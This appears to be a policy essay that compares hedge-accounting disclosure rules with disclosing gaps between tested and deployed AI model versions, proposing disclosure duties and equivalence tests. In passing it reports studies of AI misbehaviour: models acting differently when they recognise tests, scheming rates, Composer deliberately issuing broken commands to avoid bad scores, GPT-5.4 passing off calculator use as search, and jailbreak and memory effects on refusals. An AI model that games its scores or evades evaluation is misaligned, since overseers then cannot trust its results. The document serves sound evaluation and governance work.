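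A company may refer readers to another document instead of repeating the information, but that document must be available to the same readers, on the same terms and at the same time as the financial statements. The IFRS Foundation considers the statements incomplete without the information referred to.

US companies follow rules that began as FASB's *Accounting for Derivative Instruments and Hedging Activities* (1998) and are now part of the standard ASC 815. To use hedge accounting, a company must document at the start what it is hedging and how it will judge whether the hedge works. It must expect the hedge to be "highly effective" and reassess its effectiveness at least every three months. The standard doesn't define "highly effective" with a number, but accountants commonly use a range of 80% to 125%. Because the company chooses its method in advance, it can't pick the most flattering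 calculation after seeing the results.

### What changed when LIBOR ended

A government normally has to stop using hedge accounting when it changes an important term of a swap, such as the reference rate. This rule would have applied to governments that had to replace LIBOR in their contracts when it ended, according to the North Carolina Office of the State Controller's *Focus Area*. GASB issued Statement 93 to add exceptions that let a government switch rates without automatically losing hedge accounting.

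IFRS 7 requires extra disclosure from companies that use similar exceptions, which give them more time to adapt. A company must name the significant reference rates it depends on, state the amount of its exposure, explain how it is managing the change, and describe the important assumptions it has made. Until the transition is complete, it must also report how much it still has tied to each old rate, so readers can follow its progress.

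GASB also tied LIBOR's acceptability to how it was calculated. Under its Statement 99, described in Bond Case Briefs' *Replacement of London Interbank Offered Rate* (2023), LIBOR stopped being an appropriate benchmark for hedges of taxable debt once its administrator no longer used the method in place at the end of 2021, which happened in mid-2023. Some LIBOR figures continued to appear for a while under a different calculation, but keeping the name did not make them acceptable. An undated safety result for an alias such as deepseek-chat has the same weakness, because the alias can stay the same while the model behind it changes.

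### Applying the comparison to AI tests

The parts of the hedge correspond to the parts of a safety test as follows:

| Hedge | Safety test |
|---|---|
| Rate on the city's debt | Deployed version |
| Rate the bank pays under the swap | Evaluated version |
| Gap between the two rates | Difference in results between the two versions |
| Effectiveness test | Comparison run |
| Loss of hedge accounting | Loss of the right to present the old result as describing the deployed version |

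The last row would be a new rule for AI. Under it, a developer whose comparison run showed a large difference could still be free to sell the model, but would have to stop relying on the old result and either test again or say that it had no current result. Critics of mismatched tests often combine the decision about whether the model can be sold with the decision about whether the old result can be used.

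GASB's treatment of percentage-of-LIBOR swaps is the most useful part of the comparison. A government can skip the calculation only if the terms of the hedge and the debt are nearly identical. Once it knows of a real difference, it must do the calculation, even if it has a plausible explanation for why the difference should be small and the two rates have moved together for decades. OpenAI gave explanations of this kind when it kept o1's old results because the base model was the same, and when it called the ordinary setting's results "strong proxies" for Pro. Both are good reasons to expect a small difference, but under a rule like GASB's, OpenAI would still have had to measure it.

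For o1, that would have required OpenAI to publish both checkpoints' hacking scores on release day and update them for the improved o1 of 17 December.

The rule on cross-references fits the Pro models well. OpenAI could have relied on the GPT-5 card's explanation when it released GPT-5.4 Pro, but only if the new card had directed readers to it. Similarly, a developer that updates a chatbot every two weeks could give less detail about each version if it disclosed how often it changed the chatbot and which kinds of changes could affect safety.

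GASB's tolerances for reset and payment dates are also worth copying. The limits of 6 and 15 days are somewhat arbitrary, but everyone knows in advance which small differences don't matter. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, each large developer decides for itself when a model is "substantially modified".

### Where the comparison breaks down

Interest rates are public, and SIFMA's *Muni Swap Index Data* gives the history of its index back to 1989, so anyone who knows which two rates a city depends on can calculate the gap without the city's help. Outsiders learn much less from the names of two checkpoints, because they usually can't run the tested one. When OpenAI named o1-near-final-checkpoint, readers learned which results to doubt but not how much to doubt them. A developer therefore has to publish measurements, or at least sample outputs from the tested version, to tell readers as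 much as a city can by naming its reference rates.

The SIFMA index has a new value every week, so by September 2008 analysts had about a thousand values to compare with LIBOR. A developer may have only one pair of checkpoints, and the next pair may differ for another reason. OpenAI's one comparison of two o1-preview checkpoints isn't enough to establish the normal size of the gap. If developers published a comparison run with each major release, outsiders could eventually estimate it, though even a long record may not prepare anyone for a jump like the one in September 2008.

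A rate gap is also a single number that converts easily into money. On $100 million of debt, each percentage point costs $1 million a year. AI versions can differ on hundreds of tests at once, with some results better and some worse, and nobody has a common unit for comparing a better hacking score with a worse refusal rate. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant in October 2025, the model handled distressed users far better but gave more false answers to factual questions. A customer could not tell from an overall effectiveness score which change mattered more.

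Accountants' pass ranges would also work badly on many safety results. Suppose the tested version refuses 99% of harmful requests and the released one refuses 95%. The released version's refusal rate is 96% of the tested version's, which is inside the 90% to 111% range. But the released version answers 5% of harmful requests instead of 1%, five times as many. A rule for AI would need different limits for different tests, and would often need to apply them to failure rates instead of success rates.

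It would also have to treat higher and lower scores differently. A city wants its costs to match the plan, so GASB's ranges have limits on both sides. In a dangerous-capability test, a released model may need stronger safeguards if it scores far above the tested one, but a much lower score is little cause for concern. A small increase can also matter disproportionately if it takes the model past a threshold, whereas a city's costs rise steadily with the gap.

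The city also has reason to measure its basis risk because it pays for much of the damage from a mismatch. A developer that publishes an outdated safety result may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but other people could suffer most of the harm from a cyberattack or a dangerous answer. On this point, then, the argument for a legal duty is stronger for AI than for hedges.

Even so, some borrowers neglected risks that they would have to pay for themselves. Saber Partners' *In the News* reproduces a 2008 story about the Butler Area School District in Pennsylvania, which agreed to pay JPMorgan Chase $5.2 million to get out of a derivatives deal. The district had received less than a seventh of that for entering the deal. Joseph Fichera, the president of Saber Partners, said borrowers "never put a value on the risks". His firm advised borrowers, so he had a commercial reason to stress their need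 for advice. But the district's loss suggests that self-interest alone may not lead borrowers to measure risks carefully, particularly when officials make the decision and taxpayers cover the cost.

Independent auditors check most of these financial disclosures. For the year to June 2009, the auditors of the Alaska Housing Finance Corporation (2009) assessed its accounting principles and management's significant estimates, and concluded that its statements were fair "in all material respects". An auditor can compare a swap contract with a published rate and redo the calculation. METR, by contrast, accepted OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without verifying them. To check which version a developer had tested, an auditor would need saved checkpoints, logs of the test runs and records of what the developer was serving to users.

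## Whether developers should have to disclose a mismatch

A city that hedges its debt with a mismatched swap has to tell readers of its accounts which interest rates it relies on. The argument for a similar duty on AI developers starts from four factual claims:

1. Readers take a published safety report to describe the system they can use.
2. Differences between the evaluated and deployed versions can change safety results.
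3. The developer knows about these differences, and outsiders usually can't find out.
4. Stating the differences costs very little.

These claims create a duty only when combined with a moral principle, roughly that someone who publishes information for others to rely on should correct a likely misunderstanding if doing so is easy and silence could cause harm. Most people accept this in ordinary life. For example, someone selling a car with a clean inspection report should mention that they replaced the brakes after the inspection, even if the new brakes are probably fine.

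The claim that the developer knows about the mismatch is the weakest of the four. Outside companies often make the 4-bit copies of open models that people run on their laptops, and the original developer may never hear of these copies. The duty to disclose should therefore fall on whoever made the change, which may be a hosting company.

### Evidence that small changes alter safety results

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under different system prompts. Refusals made up 20.8% of responses under prompts to refuse requests that might enable harm, and 15.5% under all other prompts, including those to answer directly where possible.

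A model may refuse more because it is better at recognizing harmful requests or because it is more inclined to refuse any request. The researchers used *signal detection theory* to separate these explanations. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests it refuses, and let *z* convert a share into a position on the normal curve. Then *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) measures how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] measures its reluctance to refuse.

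The prompts mostly changed *c*. It averaged 0.302 under the "refuse" prompts and 0.553 under the "answer" prompts, and it rose in all 13 models. At those values, a model with a *d′* of 2.37, about the average in the study, would refuse 81% of unsafe requests under the "refuse" prompts and 74% under the "answer" prompts. Its wrong refusals of safe requests would fall from about 7% to 4%. A developer that tested such a model with a "refuse" prompt and released it with an "answer" prompt would publish a refusal rate for unsafe requests about 7 points too high.

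The result is more reliable for the ten open models, which answered 850 requests under each prompt, than for the three commercial ones. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 each, and a human checker agreed with the automated labels on 69% of the sampled responses from those three.

Lower numerical precision can change results in either direction. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* describes tests of three small models, with the main comparisons registered in advance. On 400 jailbreak prompts, a Llama model complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. A Qwen model became more permissive in a different test. The researcher took the first few words of a compliant reply from a copy of the model with its refusals removed, and had the Qwen model continue from there. It produced harmful content in 18.0%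 of cases at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. Another common 4-bit format shifted neither model, so a reader could not have predicted the results from the label "4-bit" alone.

Further training can have similar effects. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, warn that training a model for a specialized task can weaken its refusals even if the training data is harmless. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the effect varies with the model and the languages used for training and testing.

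Most of these models are far smaller than the ones large companies sell. The studies show that modest changes can alter safety results, but not how often that happens in commercial systems.

### Three duties with very different costs

"Developers should disclose mismatches" is a weaker demand than it may sound. Critics often want more than disclosure, so it helps to separate three duties:

| Duty | When it would apply | What OpenAI would have owed for o1 |
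|---|---|---|
| State the mismatch | The developer knows of a difference that could affect a result | The name of the near-final checkpoint and a description of the later training |
| Justify carrying results over | The developer uses the old result as evidence about the new version | Reasons and, where practical, a measurement of the difference |
| Retest | A new result could change a decision about release or safeguards | New runs of the tests that the later training was likely to affect |

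The four claims support only the duty to state a mismatch, because retesting takes substantial resources. The duty to justify arises when the developer cites an old result for a new version. The developer is then claiming that the result still applies, and it should be able to support that claim.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, already requires developers to disclose a mismatch and give some justification. They must specify which tested version was identical to the deployed one, or make clear that none was. If none was, they must also estimate the difference in capability, though they may do so in words rather than numbers.

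Abraham and Bucknall propose a different trigger for each level of response. Changing a component, such as the system prompt or a safety classifier, would require a log entry. A measurable drift in behaviour over a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. A full re-evaluation would follow only if capability or refusals shifted beyond a set threshold, or if a dangerous ability appeared for the first time. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative.

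Retesting needs a higher threshold than disclosure because it costs much more. Suppose a retest costs $100,000 and could prevent $10 million of harm if it revealed a problem. It is worth running if the chance of revealing one is above 1%. Writing a sentence about the mismatch might cost $100. Even if that sentence prevented the harm only a tenth as often as a retest, it would be worth writing if the chance of a problem was above 0.01%. These figures are invented, but a developer could reasonably disclose a hundred differences for every one it retests.

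Screening that takes less work than full safety tests could help a developer decide which versions to retest. Kadadekar built a screen that measures how the wording of a model's refusals changes after compression. It put 23 of 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group and flagged all ten in which refusals had fallen sharply while quality stayed roughly steady. Skipping the full tests for the low-risk group would have cut testing by about half. However, he calibrated the screen on those same 45 versions, so it could miss dangerous cases among others.

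A law could also require developers to say whether they had retested, without requiring them to retest. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist with a box for safety tests run after preference tuning or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). An empty box would give customers a reason to ask questions or run their own tests.

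### Are most differences too small to matter?

Many differences are probably trivial. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that a Gemma model with a 4-bit cache answered only about one of the 233 harmful requests it had previously refused. But with the same change, a DeepSeek model answered about 22 of the 166 it had refused, although its overall refusal rate fell only from 51.9% to 49.7%. It would therefore have been a mistake to assume from the Gemma result that a 4-bit cache was also harmless for DeepSeek.

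Measurement error makes small differences hard to interpret. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that one model's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending only on the AI judge's prompt. If a developer changed that prompt between versions, it could report a 24-point change in a model that hadn't changed. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A developer that uses a comparison run to justify relying on an old result should therefore keep the judge and its prompt fixed and report the margin of error.

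This is a good reason not to require a retest after every change, but it doesn't justify leaving the change undisclosed. If the developer has evidence that a difference is trivial, it can cite that evidence in the same sentence that discloses the difference. If it has none, readers should know that the developer is only assuming the difference is trivial.

### Would constant notices become boilerplate?

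People ignore warnings that appear everywhere, and lawyers tend to write warnings broad enough to cover anything. OpenAI's statement that production results "may vary slightly" is already boilerplate. It would be true of almost any model, so it gave readers no reason to doubt one score more than another.

A useful notice contains facts specific to one release, such as the checkpoint's name, the test date and what changed afterwards. A company can't copy those from the last card without making a false statement. Specific notices could still overwhelm readers if a company changed its system every day. The solution is to keep a full log for researchers and customers who need it, and to limit the main report to differences that could affect its conclusions. Companies would sometimes choose the wrong differences to report, but the log would let outsiders find the omissions.

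### Could disclosure help attackers?

Suppose a developer loosens its filter for questions about malware and announces the date of the change and the kinds of request that now get through. Attackers would know when to try again and what to ask. They could discover this by experimenting, but the announcement would save them time and reduce their risk of getting caught.

Developers can disclose most mismatches without giving details that would help an attacker. If a developer says it ran a test with the safety classifiers switched off, readers know how to interpret the score and attackers learn almost nothing. Naming the checkpoint doesn't help anyone get around a filter either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes one question about whether reported results came from a version other than the released one, and another about how the evaluators balanced openness against security and misuse when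 deciding which details to disclose. A developer could answer the first question in public and explain why it was withholding details about its safeguards.

The objection is strongest when the mismatch is itself a security weakness, for instance if a developer discovers that an update has disabled a filter. The developer should then be allowed to fix the filter before disclosing the mismatch publicly, as software companies commonly do with security flaws, and should tell a regulator in the meantime. Without a deadline, though, a company could use security as an excuse to delay indefinitely.

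### Would the duty punish openness?

If developers had to disclose mismatches only for safety results they publish, the two companies for which Abraham and Bucknall found no numerical safety results would have nothing to disclose. A company that published hundreds of scores would have to check which version of its system each score came from. Some companies might respond by publishing less.

A disclosure duty on its own has this problem. To avoid it, legislators would have to require a minimum level of published testing as well, as California partly does for the largest developers. They could also protect companies that make an honest mistake and correct it promptly.

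An outside evaluator that receives a model weeks before release will usually test a version that differs from the released one. If every mismatch required a retest, a developer that invited an evaluator such as METR in early would have to pay for a second round of testing, so it might invite METR later or not at all. A duty to disclose the mismatch would add only a phrase such as "an earlier checkpoint", which OpenAI already used for METR's test of GPT-4.5. The need to encourage early testing is therefore a strong argument against automatic retesting but hardly counts against disclosure.

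Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist their triggers because the triggers would raise compliance costs, lead to more audits and make it harder to change products quietly. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they don't claim that AI poses the same risks. The precedent is more convincing for keeping records than for retesting, because a new aircraft part takes far longer to design than a new system prompt.

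### Is monitoring a better use of the money?

Pre-release tests often miss problems that appear in real use, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o and the withdrawn version of o4-mini. A company with a fixed safety budget might prevent more harm by monitoring its system in use than by repeating old tests.

That is probably right for common problems that do limited damage each time. Monitoring works much less well for rare disasters, because by the time a company observes a model helping with a biological weapon, it is too late. Developers also can't monitor what people do with open weights on their own computers.

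Disclosing a mismatch would take almost no money from the monitoring budget, so the argument about money doesn't apply to it. The company also needs a record of versions to interpret what it observes. If harmful answers suddenly double, for example, staff need to know what changed in the system just before.

### An update that makes the system safer

Disclosure can be useful even when a change appears to improve safety, because a model that does better on one test can do worse on another. A reader who relies on the old report therefore won't necessarily be too cautious. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model that, after further training on mathematics problems, gave harmful answers less often than the original on one set of requests and more often on another. The 4-bit Llama model that resisted more jailbreaks also refused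 more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, which a customer might consider a fault.

The developer should say what changed after testing and report any results that got worse. If the existing version puts users at risk, the developer shouldn't have to finish a full retest before releasing the new one. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night to make it less sycophantic, compulsory tests would have left people with the more sycophantic version for longer. OpenAI could have tested the new prompt afterwards.

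### A safeguard removed for vetted customers only

A developer may turn off its hacking filters for a security company whose staff it has vetted. The public system card still accurately describes the version the public uses, but the security company uses a different one. Anthropic's sale of one model under two names, Fable and Mythos, is the clearest commercial example.

The vetted customers need to know which safeguards are missing and which published results still apply to the version they use. The public has a weaker claim to detail but a legitimate interest in knowing that such access exists, because an attack by a dishonest customer would harm other people. The developer can disclose what kind of safeguard it removed and how it vets customers without naming any of them.

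Retesting is often unnecessary here. If the developer has measured the final model's hacking ability without filters, that result shows what vetted customers can do with it. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vetting works, and testing the model again wouldn't settle that.

### A system that learns during use

Some systems have no lasting version to compare with the tested one. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions of its autocomplete model throughout the day and trains it on users' reactions. It now does something similar with Composer, its programming model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. Cursor tests each one and deploys it if it finds no significant decline.

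Composer still has a definite version at any moment, and Cursor could save and name each one. Gradual change is harder to handle. Suppose a company accepts any checkpoint whose refusal rate is no more than half a percentage point below the previous one's. After 30 checkpoints, the rate could have fallen by 15 percentage points without any checkpoint failing the test. Each new checkpoint therefore has to be close to the last fully evaluated version as well as to the one before it.

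Composer has already learned habits that Cursor didn't want. It learned to avoid a bad score on hard tasks by deliberately issuing broken commands, and later to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor caught the second habit through monitoring and changed the scoring.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests limiting how far a learning model may move from its evaluated state, logging what it has learned, and setting an explicit period for which a safety result remains valid. It also warns that a model that learns from every interaction could learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. A developer would have to keep the tests out of the training data. When the post appeared in January, its author thought leading models were still far from learning continuously.

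Memory may be a harder problem than the post suggests. The post treats it as an easier one because a developer can delete a harmful document that a model has stored, but *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that notes on harmless tasks can also make AI agents more likely to carry out harmful ones. The agents saved notes on how they had completed harmless tasks, while their weights stayed fixed, and then received harmful tasks to do in a web browser. With the notes, GPT-4o's rate of carrying out the harmful tasks rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. The rate rose for all seven models on all three sets of tests.

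The notes mostly described how to get things done, which seems to have made the agents more ready to act. In a related experiment, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, and GPT-4o's rate was 38%, close to where it started, so the content of the notes caused the increase. Each note was harmless by itself, so a developer would have no obviously dangerous document to delete. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a larger effect in a programming agent, whose rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after it built up a memory.

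A developer can't test every customer's agent, because each one has a different memory. But it can disclose that its tests used an empty memory, and it can repeat them after the agent completes a standard set of ordinary tasks, much as Zhao and colleagues did. Publishing both scores would give customers some idea of how their own agents might change. The second round should also include harmless requests, because agents that also stored notes about refusing harmful tasks became safer but began to refuse ordinary ones.

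## What a disclosure should contain and when it is due

A developer that agrees to disclose mismatches still has to decide what to write and when to publish it. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 each answer only part of that question.

### What the proposals require

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of 28 items, has the most precise rule on versions. A developer must disclose any mismatch and say whether each tested version had its full safeguards. If none of the tested versions was the deployed one, the developer gets only partial credit unless it also estimates the difference in capability, for example by running both versions on a benchmark that neither has saturated. The sample wording, for an imaginary model, gives timestamps for a near-final version and the final one, and states that the final one is identical to the version released five weeks later.

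STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself, so the GPT-5.4 card would have received none for OpenAI's explanation of its Pro models in the GPT-5 card.

*Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, covers AI tests of every kind. Developers may leave any of its fields empty, including the question about mismatched versions. Its software also collects published scores and links a model's variant names, such as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 and OpenAI GPT-4, to a stable identifier. This brings scattered scores together but could hide a mismatch if one of the names is an alias.

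Even when the tested and released versions match, a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with an audit method called TRACE. The auditor runs one version in test-like conditions and in conditions that resemble ordinary use, then compares the results. The auditor's report sets the developer's original claim beside the narrower claim that the evidence supports. It must also give the model version, date of access, sampling settings, tools and any excluded cases, partly to guard against silent updates.

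Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims a rate below 10% in real use. If other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 percentage points higher when the model doesn't suspect a test, the real rate would be about 25%, and the developer would have to withdraw the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied TRACE only to published accounts of three incidents, so its value in a live audit is unproven.

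Their idea combines neatly with a comparison run. Let *P*(*v*, *c*) be how often version *v* misbehaves in context *c*. The developer publishes the rate for the evaluated version in a test, and users need the rate for the deployed version in ordinary use. The gap between them is:

*P*(deployed, use) − *P*(evaluated, test) = [*P*(deployed, test) − *P*(evaluated, test)] + [*P*(deployed, use) − *P*(deployed, test)]

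A comparison run measures the difference between the two versions' test results, and TRACE estimates the difference between the deployed version's behavior in tests and in real conversations. Suppose the evaluated version misbehaves in 2% of tests, and the deployed one in 3.5% of tests and 5% of real conversations. The change of version then accounts for half of the 3-percentage-point gap between the original test result and real conversations. A developer that tested exactly what it released would still underestimate the real rate by 1.5 points.

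Abraham and Bucknall deal mainly with changes made after release. They set out three kinds of trigger for a log entry, updated documentation or a full re-evaluation.

| | STREAM | *Evaluation Cards* | TRACE | Abraham and Bucknall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Benchmarks of any kind | Safety claims based on tests | Changes after release |
| Version | Every version tested, with any match to the deployed one | Whether results came from a version other than the released one | Version and date of access | A fixed snapshot that customers can request |
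| Settings | Active safeguards, prompts, tools | Prompting and sampling settings | Sampling settings, tools, scaffold | Log of changes to prompts, classifiers, tools, routing and computing |
| Size of the difference | Estimate needed for full credit | Flags scores that differ between sources | Measured between contexts, on one version | Measured against thresholds |
| Result | Grade for each item | List of gaps in the reporting | Narrower claim | Log entry, new documentation or retest |

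### How existing reports score

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. At least one report satisfied 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, but the reporting on individual tests was much less complete. The best-documented test of o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, the best for Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19.

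None of the three companies gave concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions about the model's abilities wrong, so readers could not tell which later changes should cast doubt on those conclusions. All three reports came out before STREAM, and McCaslin and Righetti helped write the standard, so the scores are a fair guide to what was missing but not to how well companies would do if they tried to comply.

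Reporting is also incomplete outside biology and chemistry. *Evaluation Cards* covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

Readers may not be able to tell what a company's tests measured, even if they know the tests covered the released version. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Z.ai ran its final biology and chemistry tests of GLM-4.6 on the released version, but describes none of those tests.

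### A list of contents

Putting the useful parts of these proposals together, a disclosure should contain:

1. the exact names and dates of the evaluated and deployed versions, and any alias for the deployed one
2. the differences between them in each layer, from the weights to the computing budget, including the layers that did not change
3. the version that produced each result
4. the reason for applying each old result to the deployed version
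5. any comparison runs, with the number of prompts, the margin of error and the largest difference the developer had decided in advance to accept
6. the likely direction of any remaining error
7. the events that would void the claim, including an expiry date

The developer already has the facts for the first three items. The next three take some judgment, and comparison runs also take computing time. Companies have neglected the last item most, judging by the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored.

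Here is the list filled in for an invented model, Alder 2:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Evaluated: alder-2-0210, from 10 February. Deployed: alder-2-0303, on sale from 15 March, also as alder-latest |
| Differences | Weights: three more weeks of training on instructions and tool use. Classifiers: off in tests, on in the product. System prompt, tools, routing, precision and computing budget: unchanged |
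| Version behind each result | Long biology tests and expert red teaming: 0210. Biology quiz, hacking exercises and harmful requests: both |
| Reasons for keeping old results | Long biology tests: no biology in the later training, and the quiz result stayed within its margin. Red teaming: too expensive to repeat |
| Biology quiz, 2,000 questions | 61% before, 62% after. Accepted increase: 5 points. Within the margin |
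| Hacking exercises, 400 tasks | 22% before, 31% after. Accepted increase: 5 points. Outside the margin |
| Unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful requests | 2.0% before, 3.5% after. Accepted increase: 1 point. Outside the margin |
| Likely error | The red-teaming result probably understates what the deployed version can do with tools |
| Void if | The biology classifier changes, the model gets new tools, its hacking score passes 40%, or 15 September arrives |

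The developer can still sell Alder 2, but it has to give the scores from the two rerun tests, 31% and 3.5%, as the product's results and stop citing the older figures. Repeating the red teaming is a separate decision. The higher hacking score suggests that the model has become better at using tools, so the developer has good reason to bring the experts back for tasks that involve tools. Repeating their factual questions would probably waste money.

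### Reading the comparison run

Alder 2's evaluated version gave 20 unsafe answers to the 1,000 harmful requests, and the deployed version gave 35. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.020 × 0.980/1,000 + 0.035 × 0.965/1,000), or about 0.73 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 1.5-point difference is about 0.1 to 2.9 points. The deployed version is therefore probably worse, but the increase could be negligible or more than double the original rate.

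The developer can narrow this interval by comparing the two versions' answers to each request. Suppose 10 requests got unsafe answers from both versions, 10 only from the old one and 25 only from the new one. The interval is then about 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points.

Now suppose the developer had used only 200 requests and got the same percentages, with 4 unsafe answers before and 7 after. The interval would run from about −1.7 to 4.7 points. Because it includes zero, the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference", even though the result would also fit a rise from 2.0% to 6.7%. The developer could report this only because the smaller test is too weak to detect much, so a company that wanted to report no significant difference would have a reason to test less.

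To claim that two versions are equivalent, the developer has to show that any increase is smaller than a margin *M*. It has to choose *M* before it sees the results, as with the limits for a hedge. If *d* is the measured increase and *SE* its standard error, the claim passes when *d* + 1.96 × *SE* is less than *M*. For Alder 2, that sum is 2.9 points, so the claim fails at a margin of 1 point. The 200-request test fails too, because its upper limit is 4.7. A small test makes the claim harder to pass because it has a larger standard error.

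Unsafe answers need only an upper limit, because a drop in them would be welcome. The developer would also need a lower limit for a score whose fall might be harmful, such as the share of safe requests that a model answers.

The margin also determines how many prompts the test needs. If both versions really give unsafe answers 2% of the time, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98/*M*² prompts per version, or about 3,100 at a margin of 1 point. With 1,000 prompts, even an unchanged model would pass only about 36% of the time. Alder 2's developer should have done this calculation first and written a longer test.

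*M* should depend on what would change the developer's decision. If users send 50,000 requests of this kind a month, each extra percentage point means 500 more unsafe answers a month. From a starting rate of 2%, a 1-point margin permits a 50% increase. A half-point margin would be safer and would need about 12,300 prompts per version. For requests where a single answer could contribute to many deaths, no practical number of prompts would allow a small enough margin, and the developer would do better to measure what the model can do without its safeguards.

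The test also has to be hard enough to reveal a difference. OpenAI reported that o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Reed and colleagues point out that when SecureBio later required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. An equivalence test in the easier format would have missed this 9-point gap.

### When each part is due

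On release day, a developer should name the versions, describe how they differ and state which version produced each result. OpenAI provided this information for o1 two weeks after release. STREAM also has an item on how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment. This is worth including because a comparison run that finishes an hour before launch can hardly affect the decision.

Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger is the easiest to apply after release. It requires a log entry within a fixed period when a company changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing rule, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Staff already know when they have made such a change, but they can't know whether behaviour has drifted or a dangerous ability has appeared until they test for it. A rule that relied only on the drift and capability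 triggers would therefore never apply to a company that didn't test for these changes.

The log entry should therefore come first and prompt the tests. The developer could publish it on the day of the change and run a quick comparison within two weeks. If the comparison showed drift, the developer would update the documentation, and if a score passed the capability threshold, it would start a full re-evaluation. For a planned update, the developer can run the comparison before launch and delay the launch if the result is bad. It can release an urgent safety fix before testing it. OpenAI came close to this schedule with its GPT-5 update of October 2025, publishing a notice on the day of the update and measurements 24 days later.

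### Checking the forecast after release

A developer that says an old result still applies is predicting how the deployed version will behave, and it can check that prediction against real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to make checkable predictions, called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying information and cuts each conversation off after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next answer. An AI grader counts several kinds of bad answer to forecast how often they will occur. After release, OpenAI applies the same grader to the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

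Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. The median error across all its forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

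Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a behavior the researchers call calculator hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment, which kept the model and its users the same as in real use. Most of the largest errors remained, so these came mainly from differences between the simulation's software and the product's. With a perfect copy of the product's setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is unusually direct evidence that a difference in configuration can distort a safety result even when the weights are identical.

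For GPT-5.4, the simulation also did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be.

The timing also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts in early March 2026, but improved the simulation and revised the forecasts in April, after GPT-5.4's release. They had not yet looked at the results, so they couldn't adjust the forecasts to fit. But a developer deciding whether to release the model would not have had the revised figures. The researchers, who all work at OpenAI, disclosed these changes themselves, along with two errors they corrected after seeing the results.

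Deployment Simulation largely solves the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conventional tests. However, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about once in 200,000 messages. The main study also left out business customers, the API and conversations with attached files. Developers still need dedicated tests for rare catastrophes and for tools too new to appear in past conversations.

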